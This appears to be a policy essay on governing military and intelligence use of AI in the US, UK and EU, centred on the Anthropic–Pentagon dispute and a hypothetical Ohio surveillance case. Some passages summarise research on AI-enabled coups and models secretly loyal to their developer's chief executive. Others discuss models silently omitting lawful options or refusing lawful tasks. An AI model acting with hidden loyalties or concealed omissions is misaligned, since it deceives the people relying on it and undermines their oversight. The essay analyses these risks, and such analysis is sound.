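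The committees that oversee the military get some of their information through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a provision of the act for fiscal 2026 that requires the department to notify the committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and include the reasons, though the department can add a classified annex. So if the deputy secretary waived senior review of the tank-hunting drone, Congress would find out, though perhaps after the army had begun using it.

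The same act required the department to set up a team to assess its AI models. The team has until June 2027 to write a common framework and until January 2028 to apply it to the department's major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A general chatbot would meet that threshold, but a specialized tool that twenty analysts use to profile Ohio would not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

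### The defence bills for fiscal 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much stricter rules in its draft of the next act. Like the department's directive, the draft requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association, it also tries to explain what this involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also put the department's review process for autonomous weapons into law, so a secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. The office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

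The records could matter a good deal. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that a government version of Grok contributed to work on strikes against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. At that rate, about one target every three minutes, nobody could later reconstruct the decisions from memory.

The draft would also restrict domestic surveillance, but accounts of the restriction differ. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. A memo on the bill, quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), refers to "mass surveillance of persons inside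 the United States", while the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) refers to mass surveillance of Americans.

As Bloomberg describes it, the ban would cover the forty people at the demonstration in Columbus as well as the statewide file. Under either of the first two descriptions, it would protect the foreign student in Ohio, whom OpenAI's contract probably leaves out. The Arms Control Association considers the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills, so the department's lawyers might find exceptions in it. If the text does forbid the profiles, they would be unlawful, and the department's any-lawful-use contracts would forbid them too. The ban would not bind the FBI or a federal police agency, because the draft regulates the military.

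Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's rival bill would do more to inform Congress. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports that the bill would require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, including domestic surveillance, and to notify Congress of them. The committees would then hear about the Ohio profiles from the department itself. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would instead prohibit three uses of AI outright, including domestic mass surveillance and the launch of nuclear weapons, according to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026).

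#### Reporting incidents

Both chambers also want the department to track problems with its AI. The House version of the defence bill would create a programme to identify, analyse and fix problems that arise at any stage from an AI system's development to its operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

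These measures suit the case of the drone that mistakes a school bus for a tank, but they are poorly suited to the Ohio profiles because the model that writes those profiles is working as its users intended. The nurse's profile contains an error, but nobody at the agency has noticed it, so nobody would report it.

Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand developers' reporting of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A developer can report only the incidents it can see, so even a strict reporting duty would reveal little about a model on a classified network.

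#### Where the bills stand

The House passed its bill on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, or 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk. A motion to open debate on the Senate's version had failed eight days earlier, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats voted against the motion, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the military action in Iran and the level of spending, not the AI provisions.

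Staff of the two armed services committees have since been negotiating a joint text in private. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text could appear within days. It isn't publicly known whether the text still includes the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration usually lobbies for last changes at this stage, and it has spent the year arguing that lawful use should be the only limit. Both bills expire if Congress doesn't enact a final version by 3 January 2027.

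### A new majority and an order to contractors

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over on 3 January. Adam Smith and Jack Reed are in line to chair the two armed services committees, and Smith has said that oversight of the department will come first. Lau and colleagues report that the party's plans include investigating how federal agencies use AI surveillance tools. Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas without Republican support.

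Democrats will find it harder to pass laws. They hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 if everyone votes. Their best chance is probably to attach limits on AI to a bill the president needs, such as the next defence act. If the current negotiations drop Reed's text, he could revive it then as committee chairman.

The White House has prepared for the investigations. In November its counsel, Will Scharf, told agencies to seek approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). A committee that gets no answer from an agency would naturally turn to the agency's suppliers, and on 20 November President Trump also signed an executive order about suppliers.

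If a House committee asked OpenAI how many requests about Americans its classifiers had flagged on the department's systems, the executive order would require OpenAI to notify the White House and the department immediately. OpenAI would also have to withhold any communications that they consider protected by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some deliberations confidential. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) explains that agencies must consider penalties for contractors that don't comply, such as ending their contracts or barring them from new ones. The order also covers subcontractors, so it probably applies to a developer that supplies a model through Palantir.

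A count of flagged requests is hardly a confidential deliberation, so the White House might let OpenAI provide it. But IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty' for Sharing Information* (2026) points out that the duty to notify applies even when nothing is privileged. If the committee also asked for the prompts themselves, the White House could argue that they are communications between the executive branch and a contractor, and tell OpenAI to withhold them.

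The administration says that it wants to protect confidential information and avoid a separate legal dispute with every contractor. Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege, and a supplier's staff may well know things that the government can legitimately keep secret. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, argues that a company may lose its government business under the order if it talks to Congress without notifying the administration, but may be in contempt if it defies a valid subpoena without a lawful claim of privilege. She also thinks that the order may violate contractors' freedom of speech. No court has ruled on the order yet.

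The executive order binds contractors only if agencies impose its duties on them, and the Office of Management and Budget has no deadline for its guidance, according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026). It is also unclear how the order fits with whistleblower laws. The order concerns requests from Congress, so it doesn't obviously apply to an engineer who approaches a committee on her own.

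If a witness defies a subpoena, the committee can ask its chamber to hold the witness in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A civil lawsuit to enforce the subpoena can take longer than a Congress lasts. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. Even a well-run investigation of the Ohio profiles might therefore report long after the agency had used them.

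### The British system of judges and complaints

In the United Kingdom, a judge would consider the Ohio file before an intelligence agency could examine it. British law calls such a file a bulk personal dataset, meaning a set of personal data in which most people are of no interest to the agency and unlikely to become so. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ generally need a warrant to keep and examine one, even if they bought the data legally.

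The warrant requires two approvals. A minister first decides that it is necessary, for example for national security, and that the intrusion is proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews the minister's decision. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can appeal only to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the system. In urgent cases the agency can start before this review, but a commissioner has to review the warrant within three working days. An amendment in 2024 relaxed the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as public directories, but a dataset of everyone's movements over a year would be hard to fit into that category.

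The prime minister appoints the commissioners for fixed terms, but only on the recommendation of senior judges, and normally can't dismiss one without a vote in Parliament. Their office also inspects more than 600 public bodies that use investigatory powers. Inspectors can read an agency's records on the spot, so they could check whether the warrant allowed the searches that analysts ran. It is less clear how they would treat a model that reads everyone's records and shows an analyst six names.

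When the commissioner learns of a serious error that has caused someone significant harm, he must tell that person if he considers it in the public interest to do so. The nurse in Dayton has no equivalent right, whereas a British nurse might get a letter saying that an agency had confused her with her neighbour and that she could take the matter to a tribunal.

#### Complaints without proof

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about surveillance by public bodies. It charges no fee and doesn't require complainants to prove that they were spied on, which the plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not do. Instead, the tribunal can demand the agency's secret records and examine them in private. It can also cancel a warrant, order the agency to destroy records and award compensation.

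Suspicion alone isn't always enough. After a campaign by Privacy International, more than 600 people around the world asked the tribunal whether GCHQ had spied on them. The tribunal ruled in 2016 that each person had to show some reason, specific to their own circumstances, why they were at risk. The nurse's repeated searches might meet this requirement, but most of the other people in the Ohio file would have no such reason to give.

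Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney, two journalists in Northern Ireland, complained to the tribunal in 2019 because they thought the police might have monitored them after their documentary about an unsolved massacre. The case revealed several operations they hadn't known about. In December 2024 the tribunal held that the police had acted unlawfully in trying to identify their sources, and awarded them £4,000 each. An American court would probably have dismissed the case at the start.

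Most complainants learn only that the tribunal has made no determination in their favour. The tribunal gives this answer whenever it finds nothing unlawful, so it could mean that nobody spied on them or that somebody did so legally.

The judges also depend on what the agencies tell them. In January 2023 the tribunal found that MI5 had for years held intercepted data without proper safeguards, including limits on how long it could keep the data. Ministers and judicial commissioners had approved warrants without knowing about the problem, much as American judges approved FBI wiretaps based on inaccurate applications. The tribunal declared that MI5 had broken the law, but didn't cancel the warrants.

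The British warrant for bulk datasets covers only the three intelligence agencies. A police force with the same file would have to comply with data protection law and the limits of its other powers, but it would not need a judicial commissioner to approve the dataset. A commissioner who found the profiles necessary and proportionate would approve them even if the developer's usage policy prohibited them. The system adds an independent judge to self-supervision, so it protects better against a careless or dishonest agency than against a law that allows too much.

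### The national security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to complain to a regulator about breaches and, in some cases, to get an explanation of a decision that an AI system influenced. Neither right would help a European nurse if a spy agency had made the profile, because the act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them.

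The American exemption from the civilian rules depends on which computer system is used, while the European exclusion depends on the purpose of the use. If a police force used a spy agency's model to look for burglars, the European act would cover that use, even on the same computer. This makes it harder for a government to avoid the act by choosing a particular network, but it might try to do so by describing ordinary police work as national security.

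With this exclusion, the EU left spy agencies' use of AI to the courts and oversight bodies that each country already had, some of them much weaker than the British ones. The agencies still have to follow national law, and the European Convention on Human Rights binds all EU members.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that each company is to have internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

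The auditors examine the companies, and nothing in the reported terms lets them examine how a government agency uses a model. An auditor at OpenAI could perhaps ask what the company does when a classifier flags a request from the department, since that is one of the company's own controls. But the auditor would need a security clearance and the department's permission to see the request itself.

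## Who ought to have the final say

Suppose the agency's lawyers have approved the Ohio profiles, the developer has found out about the project and still objects, and both have thought about it honestly. The judges in Anthropic's cases ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, not on which side ought to prevail in such a disagreement.

Both sides accept that either may refuse to do business with the other. In its appeal brief, Anthropic said it had never challenged the department's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He works for the America First Policy Institute, the think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. The two sides disagree about who has the final say while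 the department is still using the company's model.

### Elected officials and private companies

Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that at the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei he would not let any company dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions or object to individual uses. Under Secretary Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". Lawfare quotes him as saying the department would not let one company dictate "a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Thayer also thinks the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations".

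On this view, whoever decides whether to profile twelve million people to find six should be someone the public can remove. Voters can replace a president who decides badly, but they didn't choose Amodei and can't dismiss him.

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, shares this principle in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, although he distrusts the current administration and considers Anthropic's limits a plausible starting point. He points out that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to choose the missions of an F-35 fighter it had sold to the military. He also asks people who like Anthropic's limits to imagine a supplier such as xAI refusing to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement under a more normal administration in 2029. Whoever runs a supplier controls its veto, and the next owner might use it for the opposite purpose.

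The best reply is that voters can't punish a president for the Ohio profiles if the project is secret. Michael's appeal to Congress has a similar weakness. Congress has never decided whether an agency may profile a whole state's residents using records it bought, so a company that refuses to help isn't overriding lawmakers.

Officials who answer to voters also disagree with one another. On the day of Hegseth's deadline, Senator Edward J. Markey told him in *Letter to DoD on AI Vendor Intimidation* (2026) that humans must keep control of decisions to use deadly force and that the department must embrace safeguards on autonomous weapons.

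The F-35 comparison is also less decisive than it looks, because armies do accept conditions on weapons they buy. When the United States sells fighters abroad, American law limits their use to purposes such as self-defence, and the buyer needs permission to pass them on. A buyer can therefore accept conditions on a weapon without giving up its independence. But a government sets the conditions in that case, so the example doesn't settle whether a company should.

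A government that buys AI from abroad can also lose access to it because of a decision by the supplier's government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an American export directive of June 2026 that required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. If a Dutch intelligence agency relies on an American model, the final say over whether it can use the model may belong to officials in Washington, whom Dutch voters can't remove, just as they can't remove Amodei.

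### Commanders and refusals

An officer defending a ship against missiles may have less than a minute to act, which leaves no time to contest a refusal from the software. Thayer argues that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage, and the D.C. Circuit largely agreed.

Wei and Shu add that a state can keep a human in charge and still lose control of a decision. Suppose an officer asks a model for ways to stop an enemy convoy, and the supplier has trained the model to avoid certain tactics. The model gives her three options and leaves out two other lawful ones. She chooses freely among the three and never learns about the other two. Wei and Shu also describe a slower effect: staff get used to what the main supplier's model will do, and the institution's habits come to match the company's policies.

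These are good reasons to worry about trained refusals and hidden omissions, but they don't apply to a promise in a contract, which can't make the software stop. Models can also fail in ways other than refusing. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that Claude, like all AI models, can produce inaccurate results and behave unpredictably. A model that never refuses an order but mistakes an airliner for a missile could be more dangerous than one that sometimes refuses.

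The officer needs to know in advance where the model will refuse or make mistakes, and to have something else to use when it does. The department could tolerate a supplier's limits more easily if it could replace any model, as Wei and Shu propose, and if its systems kept working during the switch, perhaps less well.

A refusal also matters more when the task is urgent. Nobody would normally be harmed if the analyst had to wait a week for the Ohio profiles while someone outside the agency reviewed the request. Operational reliability is therefore a strong reason to keep suppliers' refusals out of missile defence, but a much weaker reason to remove their limits on surveillance.

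### What the maker knows about its model

A developer has trained its model, tested it and seen it fail for many kinds of customer. Anthropic drew on this knowledge when it said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. ACLU and CDT similarly say that agencies may use surveillance tools for more than they can do. They note that US police are known to have wrongly arrested at least twelve people after relying on mistaken facial recognition matches.

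Small error rates matter more when an agency uses a model on a whole population. Suppose the developer's tests show that its model links a phone to the wrong person one time in 200. A detective with one suspect can check the link by other means. But if an agency profiles twelve million people, about 60,000 of them will have somebody else's movements in their files. The agency might not expect this unless the developer warns it.

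But the agency can take the developer's warning seriously without letting the developer decide. Tillipman (2026) reports in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." According to Altman, the Pentagon will listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but doesn't want its opinion on whether particular military actions are good ideas. This division is sensible when the dispute is about an error rate, because the army knows better than the engineers what would be lost by waiting for a better weapon.

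The developer's expertise also covers only part of the dispute over surveillance. If a later model linked every phone to the right person, the developer would have no special knowledge of whether the agency ought to profile everyone in Ohio. The department could eventually know more than the developer even about how reliably a model performs in military work, because the department tests each new version on realistic prompts and the developer doesn't see the results in use.

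### Laws written before AI

Civil liberties groups defend the surveillance limit mainly by pointing to gaps in the law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain records held by phone and internet companies. ACLU and CDT point out that it doesn't cover data brokers. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that the Constitution doesn't protect some records that people share with a business, and its *Carpenter* decision of 2018 only partly changed this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has since described several reasons why *Carpenter* might not apply when an agency buys data. One is that the seller can consent to the sale, at least if the person concerned isn't "present" and objecting, though people are unlikely to be present when a broker sells their data to an intelligence agency.

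The groups also distrust the lawyers who interpret these laws in secret. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved a warrantless wiretapping programme called StellarWind, and later the CIA's use of torture. Other lawyers widely rejected its reasoning, but only after the opinions became public years later. So the groups think a promise to stay within the law isn't enough.

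Defenders of the government's position can accept all of this and still argue that a company shouldn't fill the gaps in the law. Lawmakers sometimes leave a practice unregulated because they want to allow it, or because they can't agree. Rozenshtein says that AI analysis of publicly available information might be what intelligence agencies need to identify real threats, and that reasonable people disagree about how much automated surveillance is appropriate. A major supplier that settles that disagreement in its terms of use is making public policy, even if its reasons are good.

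A company's limits also have gaps. ACLU and CDT cite a report that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its models on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which may include Section 702 data. The groups say this raises important questions about where Anthropic sets its limits. If the report is right, Anthropic's policy would forbid the Ohio profiles but might let an analyst ask Claude about the Cleveland cousin's emails.

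### The freedom to decline a sale

Anthropic's supporters can defend its limits by showing that any seller may set limits, whether or not these particular ones are wise. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the federal government most often buys AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms and under procurement rules meant for goods and services already on the market. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) argues that a company isn't inventing a new principle when it declines domestic surveillance work.

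Companies' freedom to decline may also help the government, because they are more willing to sell to a customer they can refuse. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology associations warned that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding, their members will "rationally recalculate" whether government business is worth the risk.

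Some of the administration's allies agreed. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of President Trump's AI action plan, argued that the designation was unnecessary because the government had "cheaper options". Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* reports that he saw the episode as part of a wider decline and called it a "death rattle of the old republic".

But freedom of contract also protects the department. Rozenshtein concludes that Anthropic may keep its limits and the Pentagon may find another supplier: "Neither side gets to conscript the other." Thayer objects that a company can't expect to benefit from being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". His objection is strongest when the department has no replacement ready. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it,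 the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

A long notice period would address part of Thayer's objection, because the company could leave without endangering an operation. It would also let the analyst keep using the model on the Ohio file for months after the company objected.

The two parties don't have equal bargaining power either. The Pentagon buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that its requirements can become de facto rules outside the military. A developer that is free to refuse may still feel it has to accept any terms the department asks for. If it does refuse, freedom of contract establishes its right to do so, but not whether its reason is good or whether the agency should make the profiles.

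### Many people who can refuse

A president who wanted to misuse the Ohio file would once have needed a large staff. Listing everyone who attended the opposition's rallies, for example, might have taken a hundred analysts, any of whom could have refused or told Congress. With an obedient AI model, one person could do the whole job. Salon's coverage of the dispute (2026) quotes a similar worry about weapons, that the military's constitutional protections depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders".

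*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, develops this idea. People who seize power illegally have normally needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems that could replace those people would remove a check that few constitutions mention. The report warns that heads of government could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Heads of AI companies could train models to be secretly loyal to them before governments use those models, or keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. So neither a head of government nor the head of an AI company should be the only check on how such systems are used.

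A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for the rally list restores one of the opportunities for refusal that AI removed. If several developers do this independently, the aide has to find one that doesn't.

A problem with letting developers set limits is that the government can probably find one that won't. According to Tillipman, Altman told his staff that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively say, "We'll do whatever you want."

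Refusals by suppliers are therefore a weaker check than refusals by soldiers. A coup leader needs much of the army at once, so he may fail if a third of it stays in barracks. The aide needs only one willing AI supplier to make the rally list.

The concern about company heads also supports some of what the government wants. If a developer might train a model to be secretly loyal to its chief executive, somebody independent of the developer has to test the model and be able to replace it. SpaceX's decisions about Starlink show how much one owner can affect a war even without a secretly loyal model.

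The case for dispersing power is strongest as a case for rules that every supplier has to follow, with several institutions checking that they do. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive branch get approval from Congress before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. This would require the agreement of people who work for neither the president nor a developer, though many would belong to the president's party.

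### Congress and contracts

Castro, Rozenshtein and Tillipman all want Congress to set the limits. So does Fox News' *Pentagon's AI battle*, which argues that America "cannot subcontract the high ground" and that lawmakers should prohibit AI-enabled mass surveillance of Americans without strict constitutional safeguards. Michael's own argument leads to the same conclusion, because if the rules are whatever Congress passes, a statute against the Ohio profiles would bind the department.

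Rozenshtein explains that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, under what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into them. Unlike a developer's policy, a statute would still apply after the military changed suppliers or a new president took office.

Tillipman thinks contracts are a poor substitute for legislation. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and it usually can't stop a breach in time. Suppose OpenAI discovered the Ohio profiles and believed they broke its contract. Under an ordinary procurement contract, OpenAI would normally have to keep performing during the dispute and seek a remedy later, usually money, so it might win its claim two years after the analyst had finished.

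Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible type of agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules. These agreements include a procedure for disputes only if the parties negotiate one. OpenAI hasn't said which type of agreement it signed. Tillipman also asks which term would prevail if OpenAI's safety software blocked something that "any lawful use" permits, and nobody outside the deal seems to know.

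She also objects to how these terms are set. Altman announced the surveillance amendment by posting an internal memo on X, with no hearing or vote beforehand.

The main objection to waiting for Congress is that it has held hearings and votes on related matters for years without producing a rule that covers the Ohio file. The limits in the pending defence bill may not survive the negotiations, and national security statutes tend to contain exceptions. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, Klare describes the exceptions in two of this year's bills as very strict, but concedes that the department "will always find a way to get around Congress, if it is determined". A waiver lets the president proceed unless Congress manages to stop him. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict would prefer Congress to vote for a system before the military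 uses it, at least when the system could kill civilians with little human involvement.

Congress might also decide badly. If it authorised the Ohio profiles after an open debate, a developer that still refused would be resisting a real democratic decision. The developer would still be entitled not to sell, but Michael's charge would be much harder to answer.

Contracts can be useful even when Congress acts. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that governments should use procurement to govern military AI. A legal review assesses whether the military may use a weapon, whereas a buyer can influence its design from the start. For example, Congress might forbid the military to profile Americans without individual suspicion, and the contract could then specify which databases the model connects to and who reads its logs. Tillipman's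 objections apply mainly when the contract itself has to impose the prohibition.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, while others would remain even if everyone knew the same facts.

| Argument | Question of fact | Question of values |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic authority | Can voters or Congress find out what officials do with AI? | Is a mistake by an elected official more acceptable than a good decision by a company? |
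| Operational reliability | How often do models refuse lawful tasks, and is a backup ready? | How much risk should soldiers bear to prevent misuse? |
| Technical knowledge | Does the developer know of faults that the department's testers would miss? | How many errors are acceptable, and who should suffer them? |
| Gaps in law | Does current law allow the profiles? | Should privacy or prevention come first while the law is unclear? |
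| Freedom of contract | How quickly can the department replace a supplier? | May a company refuse for reasons most people reject? |
| Dispersed power | Would suppliers refuse independently, and would any willing one remain? | How much efficiency should a government give up to make abuse harder? |

The harder it is for the department to replace Anthropic, the more Anthropic's limits protect people from mass surveillance, and the more power a private company has over a government decision. If another company could do the job tomorrow, the limits would barely constrain the department and wouldn't protect anyone. Anthropic's supporters therefore can't claim both that the limits don't hinder the department and that they prevent mass surveillance. They can claim something in between, such as that a refusal delays the project for some months and gives Congress time to hear about it.

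People with different values disagree most about what should happen before Congress acts. If the developer's objection prevails for now, the agency has to wait, but Congress can still authorise the profiles next year. If the agency prevails, it can delete the profiles later, but its analysts will already have read them and perhaps acted on them. Someone who mainly fears a government that knows who attended which rally will want the agency to wait, while someone who mainly fears a bomb in the stadium in Columbus will not, because the six men could attack while Congress is still debating.
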